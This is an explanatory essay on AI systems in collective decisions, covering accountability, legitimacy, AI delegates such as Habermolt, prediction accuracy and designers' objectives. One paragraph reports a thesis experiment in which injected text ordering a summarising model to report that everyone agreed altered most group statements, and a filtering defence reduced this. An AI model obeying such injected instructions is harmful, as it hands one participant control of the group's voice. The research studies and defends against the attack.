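# AI-Assisted Collective Decisions: Democratic Control or Rule by the Designers' Objectives

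## What it means to control an AI system that helps a group decide

In AI-assisted collective decision-making, an AI system helps turn many people's views into one statement, recommendation or decision. Small groups rarely need this help because everyone can speak and vote. Larger groups have relied on representatives to decide for people who once decided for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a public platform where AI agents deliberate in people's place, calls this a "legitimacy gap". Online platforms such as Pol.is and Decidim already let large numbers of people comment, debate or vote on public questions, and language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can read, sort and rewrite what those people say. The dispute is over whether control of the result lies with the participants or with whoever built the system and chose its objective.

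### Five roles in one decision

An imaginary town has 100 voters and enough money for one project: road repair (A), a library (B) or a flood barrier (C). An AI system could play at least five roles in this decision.

The most modest role for AI is summarising comments. Residents send in 300 comments, the council reads a one-page digest, and it will probably never see what the digest omits. AI could also draft options, such as by turning complaints about wet cellars into a costed proposal for a barrier, or by writing a statement that most residents would sign. It could aggregate views by taking the ballots or ratings of all 100 voters and applying a rule that yields one result. An AI delegate would speak or vote for a single resident, either by predicting what that resident would choose or by following what the resident has told it. Finally, the town could let the system decide outright. The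 system would read the budget, the rainfall records and perhaps the residents' comments, and its choice would commit the money.

Other lists divide the AI's tasks differently. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) includes translation, moderation and the rewording of citizens' contributions, and proposes checks for each, such as whether the AI treats certain ideas more harshly or translates some groups worse than others. These tasks belong with summarising and drafting, since they all alter the words that reach the people who decide. *Habermolt* makes a broader distinction between AI that mediates among people who stay present and AI that represents a person who cannot take part. Mediation is still limited by how much time and attention people can spare. A representative removes that limit but gives residents fewer chances to notice a mistake.

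### Three kinds of designer

"Designers" covers everyone who sets the question, the options, the objective, the aggregation rule or the model. In the town, these are at least three separate actors. The model developer is a company that trained a general-purpose language model and probably knows nothing about the town. A vendor built a consultation platform on that model, designed its screens, set its limits and wrote the model's instructions. The convening authority, here the council, chooses the question and the options A, B and C, decides who may take part and announces what it will do with the answer. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a city writes its own software.

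Residents have very unequal influence over the council, the vendor and the developer. They can vote the council out, and they can press it to change its contract with the vendor or find another vendor. But a town of 100 voters has almost no influence over the developer, whose choices affect every customer at once.

A vendor's seemingly minor decisions can shape how residents deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that Pol.is and a newer platform, Deliberation.io, limit how much each user may contribute and disable direct replies, because replies encourage adversarial exchanges. These limits may well be wise, but a council that buys such a platform also adopts the vendor's view of good discussion, and residents cannot answer a neighbour point by point. Some platforms give users part of this power. Deliberation.io offers AI components that communities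 can adapt and audit, and Decidim lets the organisations that use it shape how it develops. In the town, though, that organisation is the council, so the power moves from the vendor to the council and reaches voters only if the council passes it on.

The same paper separates AI that enforces norms from AI that helps participants meet norms they already endorse, and warns that enforcement risks paternalism. For example, an AI that deletes a rude comment is enforcing a norm, while one that suggests a milder wording, which the writer can refuse, is helping the writer meet it. The distinction is useful, but it works only if someone has found out which norms the residents endorse.

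### How an objective enters the system

An objective is the quantity or standard that designers build, train or instruct a system to pursue. It can enter the system at several points, and different people are responsible for each.

Training is the earliest stage. A developer typically trains a language model on a large amount of text, then adjusts it using judgements about which answers are better. If the people making those judgements preferred calm, balanced prose, the model may write that way when it summarises comments from residents whose cellars flooded last winter. The summary would then make the case for the flood barrier sound less urgent than the residents did, even though nobody intended to weaken it.

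Next, the vendor or the council writes instructions in ordinary language. One sensible instruction for a summary might ask for the five most common themes in the comments, and another might ask for every distinct concern. If only eight residents live by the river and mention flooding, their concern may disappear under the first instruction but stays under the second.

An objective is easiest to see in the aggregation rule, which turns individual preferences into one collective result. A rule that counts only first choices favours the option with the largest group of enthusiasts. A rule that also counts second choices can produce a different winner from the same ballots. Some systems use bridging, which gives more weight to a statement endorsed by people who otherwise disagree than to one with the same number of supporters from a single camp.

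Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) doubt that designers can avoid responsibility for an objective by picking the correct one. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook, they write that no established science tells anyone which goal to optimise for, and that a single goal may be a gross simplification of what a society wants. One chapter they describe has AI help to design the voting rules themselves, so that the rules reflect historical patterns, community satisfaction and human values. Someone must still decide how much a satisfied majority should count against a past pattern of neglect. An objective may be defensible, and residents may share it, but a designer cannot present the choice as purely technical.

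### Accountability

If the digest leaves out the flood barrier and the river then rises, residents will want someone to answer for it. The standard account of accountability is Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which concerns the European Union and predates the present AI systems. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor owes an explanation. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper on whether advanced AI could hold public authority, condenses this into transparency, answerability and sanctionability.

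Bovens insists that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, since publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it or reply. He also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish but often secure redress. The consequences need not follow, but their possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

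In the town's case, a vendor that posts its instructions online is transparent. It is answerable if the council can summon it to explain why the instructions asked for only five themes, and fully accountable if it could lose the contract over a bad explanation. The council itself answers to several forums. Voters can remove it, courts can review whether it acted lawfully, and auditors can examine its spending. Bovens also lists professional bodies and civic groups, though he notes that civic groups often lack the power to judge and impose consequences.

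He also describes "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a policy, outsiders struggle to establish who did what and who should answer for it. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole responsible, start with whoever is at the top, pick out any member, or judge each person's own contribution. The flood-barrier digest has passed through a developer, a vendor and a council before anyone reads it, so the difficulty arises even without a large bureaucracy.

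He treats control as wider than accountability, because control includes orders, laws and incentives that direct conduct in advance, while accountability usually concerns past conduct. He also says that participation is not a form of accountability, because consulting people adds their views to a policy process but does not by itself make anyone justify the outcome or face consequences for it. For example, all 100 voters could fill in every questionnaire and still have nobody they could question about the result.

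### Legitimacy, perceived and actual

Legitimacy, the right to make decisions for others, is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Surveys can measure this belief, which is more clearly called "perceived legitimacy". In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether the power is justified, whatever people believe.

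People can believe a decision was rightful when it was not. Suppose 80 of the 100 voters tell a pollster that the choice of the library was rightful. Their answer matters to a council that needs cooperation, but those 80 may not have known that the digest had omitted the river. Some theorists object to separating belief and legitimacy too sharply. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their acceptance of it.

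Philosophers also disagree about where the right to decide comes from. On a procedural view, it comes from a fair process. If every voter had an equal say and an honest account of the options, the library has a rightful claim to the money even if the river floods a year later. On a results-based view, a body earns authority by deciding well. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential version, an authority is normally justified when people who follow its directives act better on the reasons that already apply to them than they would by relying on their own judgement. Many accounts combine the two standards. The conflict between them is most visible when a system is good at choosing but nobody gave it the right to choose, which is why theories of rule by AI rely on results.

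Another standard is non-domination, which Rost takes from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily with them. A vendor that could change the instructions without asking anyone would have such a capacity over the town, even if it never did so. The usual protection is contestability, the ability of those affected to challenge a decision and have it changed.

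### Where the five roles fall

In *From Chatbots to Policy Makers*, the philosopher Sung Jun Han (2025) calls an AI system democratic if its inputs come from citizens, and binding if its output takes effect as the decision. Advisory output only informs the people who decide. His example of a democratic and binding system is "Enlightened Preference Voting", in which all citizens submit their preferences, their background and answers to a test of political knowledge, and a fixed procedure computes what they would want if they were fully informed. His example of a non-democratic and binding system is Multivac, a computer in an Isaac Asimov story that settles an election by questioning a single, supposedly typical voter. He classifies chatbots as democratic and advisory, and the YouTube algorithm as non-democratic and advisory.

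The town's five roles do not each fit into one box, because the council's choices decide where some of them land.

| Role | Source of the input | Does the output bind? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising comments | Residents | No | Democratic, advisory |
| Drafting options | Residents or council staff | No, but a ballot then limits voters to the listed options | Either, advisory |
| Aggregating views | Residents | Only if the council has committed itself to the result | Democratic, advisory or binding |
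| Voting as a delegate | The resident whom it represents | Yes, if the votes count | Democratic, binding |
| Deciding outright | Residents, or budget and flood data alone | Yes | Either, binding |

Consent may matter as much as how a system is classified. Han's *Curriculum Vitae* outlines a paper in progress on AI delegates that receive a citizen's vote only after a structured dialogue about that citizen's values, and only for as long as the citizen wishes. A citizen who can withdraw the vote at any time has more control than one who cannot, though both delegates count as democratic and binding.

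A larger gap is the procedure between input and output, which Han considers mainly to ask whether a system is complex enough to count as AI. He sets aside how designers should build and monitor algorithms, assuming that acceptable criteria are already in place. Enlightened Preference Voting therefore qualifies as democratic no matter who writes the knowledge test or decides how far a poor score shifts a person's recorded preference. Rost, citing Han's later journal article on the four categories, describes the first axis as one of democratic and non-democratic *process*, which would be a stricter test. Residents can supply every input to a system whose workings they had no part in choosing, and much of the disagreement about AI in collective decisions is about this case.

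### Which humans?

Calls for human control of AI also tend to leave unclear which humans should have it. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced Prime Minister Andy Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Its first guardrail is that AI "does what we want", and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, and against that danger control by almost any human is better than none. But "we" is a broad word. The announcement also says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, and in the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister says that "Governments and the public" must be informed of the risks.

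In the town those are different people. Because the developer's engineers are human too, an engineer who can shut the model down satisfies the demand for human control, even if none of the 100 voters has any say over what the model does.

There are four main positions on whose control should count and how much of it is needed. Advocates of participation hold that citizens can control AI by taking part directly, provided that their contributions shape the result. Critics of the designers' power reply that whoever sets the objective and the aggregation rule has largely settled the outcome before anyone takes part. Others welcome AI as a source of information and advice but would leave every binding decision to people. Defenders of rule by results think an AI system could rightfully decide for a group if its decisions reliably served the members better than their own would.

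## The view that citizens can control AI by taking part directly

Advocates of participation start from the effort it requires. A resident who wants a say in the town's budget has to read the proposals, put a view into words and cast a vote, and few people have time to do that often. Elections require very little effort from voters. The forum post *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale* objects that ballots let people choose between candidates but not issues, so they settle for whoever roughly matches their views. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, call this bundling. Each candidate stands for a package of policies, which spares voters from judging every policy separately, but the package may not be one that any voter would have put together.

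Language models reduce all of these burdens. A model can explain a long budget in a page and answer questions about it, turn a resident's rough notes into a clear submission, and even vote on small questions according to views the resident has already expressed. Citizens could then give instructions on hundreds of separate policies, whereas now they choose a candidate every few years. Designers would still build the system, but the public's detailed instructions would leave them much less room to choose its objectives.

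The public has changed an algorithm's objective before. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The older system was based on time on the waiting list and the recipient's expected extra years of life, and critics asked whether it treated older people fairly and took enough account of medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years, and Tessler and colleagues, who are researchers at Google DeepMind, ask whether AI could make consultation of that quality quick enough for regular use.

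### Fishkin's trilemma

The obstacle they have in mind is a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. It involves three democratic goals: political equality, meaning that everyone's voice or vote counts the same; mass participation; and deliberation, in which citizens think an issue through before deciding. Institutions tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third. A referendum gives millions of people equal votes but does not require them to consider the question first. An online forum lets anyone join the debate, but organised interests can dominate it. Deliberative Polls, which bring a representative sample of people together to study and discuss an issue, give participants an equal voice and time to think but leave out nearly everyone else.

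Tessler and colleagues think AI can ease this conflict, and they cite 2023 work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who agrees. Their first reason is scale. No human facilitator could merge a thousand written opinions, but the largest models in 2025 could take in about a thousand times as much text at once as those in 2022. They sketch a discussion among 1,000 residents at 100 online tables of ten. An AI system finds common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents can read the statements at every level, so if their table's point is dropped, they can see where.

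AI might also improve discussion. Before a group meets, an assistant could explain the issue to each person, test their assumptions and help those who struggle to put their case into words, which would also make the discussion more equal. If a system combines people's rankings by a stated rule, anyone can see how much weight each person has, and the rule can give minorities more weight.

Participation gains the most of the three goals, but the evidence is thin because Tessler and colleagues build on experiments with groups of no more than five. They warn that a system seeking approval from a very large group may produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is based on opinions that nobody held. The gains in equality and deliberation depend more on the designers. An assistant that briefs every resident also selects the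 facts they see, and a model may misread people who do not write standard English.

### How an AI delegate works

Even an efficient discussion takes up people's time, so some advocates would have AI delegates take part on citizens' behalf. César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". Each citizen would control a separate delegate, rather than voting for a single AI politician. Voters have shown little interest in AI politicians. Gudiño and colleagues note that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

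The public platform Habermolt shows how this can work from start to finish. A user first gives their views in an interview with the delegate. The delegate saves whatever it judges worth keeping in a free-text memory, which it uses in every later discussion. Habermolt's founders, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, admit that the interview can steer people. Their example, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), is a proposed ban on social media for under-15s. A parent asked about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but the same parent may lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

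The delegate then argues the user's position. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. The user may not know the discussion exists. The user can also send the delegate to a particular discussion, and the delegate then interviews the user on that topic before joining.

Habermolt lets any delegate propose a statement for the whole group, and every delegate ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, picks the winner. Suppose the town's 100 delegates use it to rank the three projects. Forty put the road first, the library second and the flood barrier last. Thirty-five rank them barrier, library, road, and the other 25 rank them library, barrier, road. The road would win on first choices alone. But the library beats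 the road by 60 to 40 and the barrier by 65 to 35, so the library wins under the Schulze method. Sometimes the comparisons run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case, the method traces chains of wins from each option to each rival and rates each chain by its weakest win. The winner is the option whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

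New statements keep arriving after delegates have voted. According to *Habermolt*, the platform inserts each one in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegate next reviews it. This is a reasonable default, but it means part of a person's recorded vote may come from neither the person nor the delegate.

Finally, users can correct the delegate or withdraw what it has submitted. They can edit its memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements, or ask it to rewrite an opinion, and the platform recalculates the result after each change. Since users are usually absent, a weekly email shows them the recent action that another AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

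### How well delegates predict people

The most detailed accuracy figures come from 2024 and are out of date, because the models tested are several generations old. Gudiño and colleagues used data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers compared pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes. They trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of personal details.

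The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, correctly predicted 77% of people's choices between two proposals, and three others predicted about 70%. Guessing would be right half the time. The models also did better, in 21 of 24 comparisons, than a rule that left-wing people always choose proposals from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's programme and conservatives always choose Jair Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty can't predict the choice, the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time.

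This is some way from personal representation, because two left-wing graduates of the same age and sex in the same city would have had identical delegates in the main test, however much they disagreed. The method was more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers gave each proposal a "win rate", the share of its comparisons that it won. They measured how closely the win rates from a small sample matched those of all 267 people, using R², a statistic that reaches 100% for a perfect match. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, scored roughly 30%. When a model trained on that sample predicted the choices of additional participants, the score rose to about 75%. The benefit shrank as samples grew. Because the participants were volunteers, the results do not show what Brazilians in general wanted.

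All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. Errors matter more when they fall unevenly like this, because they can reverse a vote. Suppose 55 of the town's voters prefer the flood barrier and 45 prefer the road, and that delegates vote correctly for about 65% of the barrier's supporters and 80% of the road's. The barrier then receives about 36 votes from its own supporters and 9 by mistake from the road's, 45 in all. The road wins with 55, although most voters preferred the barrier and the delegates voted correctly for about 72% of all voters.

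Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full use in such systems. Newer models probably predict better, but higher average accuracy would not by itself close the gap between groups. Gudiño-Rosero, the Brazilian study's first author, therefore asks in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) for whom a delegate is accurate, under what political conditions and at which stage.

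The thesis also tests sabotage, using opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. One contribution in each group contained a "prompt injection", text meant to make the model disregard the other opinions, such as an order to report that everyone agreed. Without a defence, 57.9% of the group statements changed their stance. Groups with evenly balanced opinions were the most vulnerable. When the injected text favoured the proposal, 79.2% of their statements moved to agreement. A defence that filtered out suspicious text and trained the model to count opinions for and against before writing cut the overall rate to 20.2%, but it also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The tests used small models and simple attacks, so the rates will not carry over to other systems. However, a participant who can take over the group's statement has far more than an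 equal say, and opening a process to millions of people increases the number who might try.

A different test is whether a delegate leads the group to the same result as the person would have. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard. The work was first presented in 2023, so its results are also dated. Let π\* stand for how the people would behave, π̃ for how their delegates behave, and Q for how much each person values the outcome. The test measures the largest gap between the expected Q under π\* and the expected Q under π̃ across all the procedures and valuations under consideration. A delegate may use quite different words from the person's, as long as this gap stays small.

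Their data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, read a draft statement from an AI mediator and wrote a critique, which the mediator used to revise the draft. The delegates took over only the critique. The researchers trained them on data from 1,828 participants and tested them on data from the other 462. In one example, a participant accepted some wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The smaller trained delegate only agreed with the draft, while the larger one also said that the tax should not be so severe that people left.

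Trained delegates caused little or no loss in predicted approval of the final statement, even when they replaced everyone's critique, while untrained ones caused a significant loss. But AI models did the scoring, and no participant judged whether the delegate had spoken for them. Equal outcomes also show that a delegate is faithful only when the person had some influence to begin with, because any delegate would produce the same result if the procedure ignored what that person wrote. Jarrett and colleagues observed that their mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, which would explain why replacing a single person's critique made little difference. The researchers intended their delegates for simulating and improving decision procedures, and explicitly did not propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

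### Whether people correct their delegates

Users' corrections are meant to make up for errors in prediction, and Habermolt offers the best evidence so far on whether people make them. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted on the platform, only eight had revised one.

Low use of the correction tools may be a problem, because there are signs that the delegates were not usually right. Opinions that delegates wrote on their own initiative resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means the same. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, although nearly all the delegates had substantial notes on their users. Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive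 opinions. *Habermolt* treats these results as a hint that the model's own leanings influenced the opinions. The comparison with interview-based opinions is rough, because it included only 33 of them and people who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who do not.

Low and Duys, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, conclude that a delegate nobody corrects stops representing its user and instead "reflects the firm that built its foundation model". That would give control to the developer, the designer over whom citizens have the least influence. They also note that people have little reason to check a delegate when the outcome changes nothing, as was generally true on their platform. Users might be more careful if a delegate were voting on their rent. No experiment has yet tested this with real stakes, so the eight revisers out of 91 show that the right to correct a delegate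 can go unused, but not that it always will.

Changing a delegate's memory also affects only what it writes from then on. Opinions it has already submitted in other discussions stay as they were until the user finds and edits each one, which takes more work the more discussions the delegate has joined. The platform also cannot distinguish a user who is fixing a mistake from one who has changed their mind.

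### What people lose by staying away

That last distinction matters because discussion is supposed to change minds. A delegate that works from last month's interview can only represent what the resident wanted last month. A resident who wanted the road repaired might have switched to the flood barrier if they had been there to hear a neighbour describe a ruined cellar. Taking part also has a civic value of its own, since people learn to argue, listen and accept compromise through practice. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali make both points in arguing against handing democratic work to language models. Gudiño-Rosero adds the risk of "political deskilling", in which people who trust their delegates stop trying to understand what they are voting on.

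Defenders of delegates reply that a preference can still change if the person keeps coming back. Some designs allow this through several rounds. In the Habermas Machine, for example, an AI mediator drafts statements for a group, and people criticise a draft and receive a new one. Tessler and colleagues suggest also showing participants how the system predicts they will rank each statement, so that they can correct its predictions immediately. The system could also ask a question whenever it was unsure. Habermolt users may likewise reconsider their views after reading the winning statement, though its developers concede that they cannot tell whether deliberation by delegates changes anyone's mind.

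This reply works for designs in which people stay involved. It is much weaker for delegates, because their appeal is that they save people time, and the extra rounds would take up that time again. Low and Duys offer a more modest defence of delegates. They accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, and that predicting someone's preference does not confer a mandate to act for them. Their delegates are for people who would otherwise have no voice, such as tenants who cannot attend the committee that sets their rent. For these people, an imperfect delegate may well be better than none. The defence fails if an authority starts to treat delegates as a reason to stop inviting the people themselves.

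### A flood of initiatives

Lower costs help anyone who wants to influence a vote, including people who want to fake public support. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) develops this objection for citizens' initiatives, which let people put a law to a popular vote by collecting enough signatures. David Altman, a political scientist who has long studied direct democracy and largely favours it, argues that such votes act as "safety valves" that let people press grievances between elections, but only where civil society is strong and public debate is informed.

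He argues that AI removes the obstacles that kept initiatives rare. With a language model, one person can draft a law in seconds that would survive judicial review, which used to take a team of lawyers. Collecting hundreds of thousands of signatures used to take a large organisation, but AI can now find likely supporters and direct volunteers to their doors. Campaigns can send each voter a different argument that suits their fears, so opponents no longer have a common debate in which to answer. Invented online personas can make a small group look like a mass movement. Unions and community groups cannot keep pace because they build support through meetings.

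Much of this is a forecast. Altman illustrates it with a fictional European vote in 2029, in which a mass deportation measure passes with 58%. His real examples of AI interference are two elections, in Slovakia in 2023 and India in 2024, and two popular votes, on Brexit in 2016 and on Chile's constitution in 2022. He does not describe AI drafting a measure or gathering signatures in any of the four. His examples of hurried popular votes, in Hungary in 2025 and Qatar in 2024, were government projects, and he identifies no role for AI in them. The evidence is therefore better for deception and the danger of haste than for a wave of initiatives drafted by AI, although such a wave is now technically possible.

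Altman proposes safeguards for direct democracy rather than abandoning it. The simplest is a compulsory "cooling-off" period between an initiative's qualification for the ballot and the vote, to allow moderated public debate. He also proposes labels on AI-generated political content, penalties for faked grassroots campaigns, publicly funded fact-checking tools for civic groups, and independent audits of the AI systems that campaigns use. He concedes that people can already remove digital labels and that legislation is slow. Chile, for example, did not update its 1993 cybercrime law until 2022. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) similarly judges that institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in democracy's interests.

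AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes an AI delegate that knows a citizen's political preferences and advises on which ballot initiatives to support. That could help a voter who faces 60 proposals instead of six. But that voter would also rely on the delegate far more and check it less, which brings back the problem of the uncorrected delegate. A cooling-off period or a limit on the number of initiatives per ballot would at least give people time to read the proposals.

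### Changing the goal

Even if delegates were accurate, users corrected them and nobody cheated, citizens would control what goes into the system but might have no control over what it does with that input. The experiments left that control almost entirely to designers. In the Brazilian study, participants could choose only among proposals that a lawyer had curated from candidates' programmes. In the British study, a language model wrote the questions based on 175 examples by the researchers, who had also built the mediator to maximise approval.

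Habermolt lets its users do more. They can propose statements and bring a delegate that runs on a different company's model. But its designers decided that each discussion should end in a single statement that as many delegates as possible can accept. The developers compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement, using AI models as judges. The platform's own method produced the statements that best represented the delegates' views, but a single model instructed to be specific produced the most practical ones. These scored 3.9 out of 5 for actionability from one judge, against 2.2 for the platform's method. A group that wanted a workable plan more than a widely acceptable statement would need a different objective, which users can choose only by running their own version of the open-source code.

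Participants control an AI system only if they can change its goal as well as comment on it. In the town, residents take part when they complain that a digest of the five most common themes left out the flooding. They have control if they can vote to include every distinct concern and the vendor then has to rewrite its instruction. Anyone could check the effect by running the same 300 comments under both instructions and seeing whether the flooding reappears. Gudiño-Rosero goes further, arguing that where a system holds political data on individuals, citizens should control the model, the code, the data and how their delegates are used.

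By this standard, the kidney consultation is better evidence for the participatory view than any accuracy figure, because it changed what the algorithm weighed. It also shows how much work it takes when the people affected have to argue about an objective rather than just supply data. AI could shorten the reading and drafting, but the residents would still need a rule for settling disagreements about the instruction, such as a simple majority or one that protects the eight households by the river, and whoever chooses that rule is also a designer.

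## The view that the designers' objectives decide the outcome

Turning a hundred opinions about a road, a library and a flood barrier into a decision requires a question, a list of options, an objective and an aggregation rule. Different choices of these can turn the same opinions into different results. Critics of the designers' power conclude that whoever makes these choices decides the outcome. On their view, supposed control by participants is actually control by the designers, who use the public's opinions only as inputs.

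The argument is older than language models and draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, cites the researcher Seth Baum's point that this theory cannot settle three questions that come before any count. Standing is about whose views matter, such as whether the town should listen to teenagers who would use the library or farmers downstream of the barrier. Measurement is about what counts as a view, such as a ranking, a score out of ten or a comment typed in a minute. Aggregation is about how to combine the views. A vote cannot answer these questions from scratch, because it already needs a list of voters, a ballot and a method of counting. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports Baum's conclusion that an aggregation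 rule is necessarily a moral choice by the AI's designer.

Designers even choose what form the result takes. *Habermolt* compares five systems, including citizens' assemblies, which produce a report; Pol.is, which produces a map of opinion clusters; and the Habermas Machine, which produces a consensus statement. The same residents would therefore get a different kind of result depending on which system the council bought.

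### Two assumptions about what is representative

Many of these choices are assumptions about what makes an output representative. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) identify two that recur across existing tools.

The "microcosm hypothesis" is that a small sample can represent a whole population. Opinion polls have relied on it since the 1930s, and citizens' assemblies rely on it too. It works well when the sample is random and everyone invited accepts. But typically only 8% to 13% of people accept invitations to citizens' assemblies, so an organiser who wants 100 members must invite roughly 770 to 1,250 people and then correct for those who don't accept. The organiser usually does this by choosing traits, such as age and sex, and setting quotas for them.

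Small samples can also miss small groups. If the council picked ten of the 100 residents at random to discuss the budget, there would be a 42% chance of picking none of the eight who live by the river. A quota for riverside addresses would solve this, but the council would need to suspect that the river mattered before hearing from anyone.

The "bridging hypothesis" is that a statement represents a group if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. On Pol.is, participants vote on one another's comments, and the software groups people with similar voting records and looks for comments that are popular across the groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, expresses the idea as an equation. It predicts how helpful user *u* will find note *n*:

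v = m + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

Here m is a constant, i<sub>u</sub> is how generously the user rates notes in general, and i<sub>n</sub> is the note's own helpfulness. The values f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Suppose users on one side have a value of 1 and users on the other have −1. For a partisan note with a value of 1, the last term adds a point for each rater on the note's side and subtracts one for each rater on the other. Only approval that viewpoints do not explain raises i<sub>n</sub>, and the system favours notes with a high i<sub>n</sub>.

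Bridging guards against a majority outvoting everyone else, but it can favour statements with little support. Revel and Pénigaud compare a partisan statement, approved by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, with a milder one approved by 30% and 35%. A rule that scores statements by their support in the less enthusiastic party ranks the milder one higher. But if the parties are the same size, 45% of people approve of the partisan statement and only 32.5% approve of the milder one. In their extreme case, 100 Democrats agree with one another and 100 Republicans agree with one another, except that one Democrat and one Republican share a couple of unusual opinions. Those opinions have 1% support in each party, while every other opinion has no support in one of the parties, so the rule selects the opinions of two people to represent all 200. A designer could require a minimum level of support,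 but would then have to choose that level.

They also report an observation by the researchers Max Nickel and Smitha Milli that the Community Notes method seems to sort users into opposing camps even when the ratings contain no such divide. If so, the software partly creates the division that a note then has to bridge.

Some newer tools don't use bridging but still need a standard. Generative social choice, a method from 2023, produces a set of statements and guarantees a form of "justified representation". If *n* people get *k* statements, any group of at least *n/k* people with similar enough views is entitled to one that represents it. With five statements for the town's 100 residents, a group of 20 qualifies, but the eight who live by the river do not. They would qualify if there were 13 statements, so the number of statements determines whether the guarantee covers them.

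### Agreement as a built-in goal

Much of the criticism of designers' objectives concerns the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a group statement and revises it in response to participants' criticisms. In each round, one language model writes several drafts and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses the Schulze method to pick the leading drafts from these predicted rankings, and participants then rank those drafts themselves.

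In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) finds the idea of democracy behind this design very narrow. Participants act alone and only four times, twice to write and twice to rank, and they never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. The designers judge deliberation by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and Palomo Hernández argues that they treat these political preferences as neutral.

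His example for fairness is a 2022 version of the system, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Suppose five people rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all rate another 5. The first statement has the higher average, 5.8 to 5, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose the second. The designers argued that the two rules would give similar results. The 2024 version combines rankings with the Schulze method, so the complaint about maximising average satisfaction applies better to the 2022 version.

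Palomo Hernández also objects to how the designers chose the questions. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that members of a democratic association must control its agenda. DeepMind's researchers wrote the examples for the model that generated the questions, and they removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. One example asked whether it would be good to "further increase" corporate taxes, and Palomo Hernández notes that "further" can imply that they have already risen a lot. He concedes that writing the questions is not strictly part of the tool, and a council could supply its own. In the town, this would move control of the agenda from DeepMind to a body that residents can vote out.

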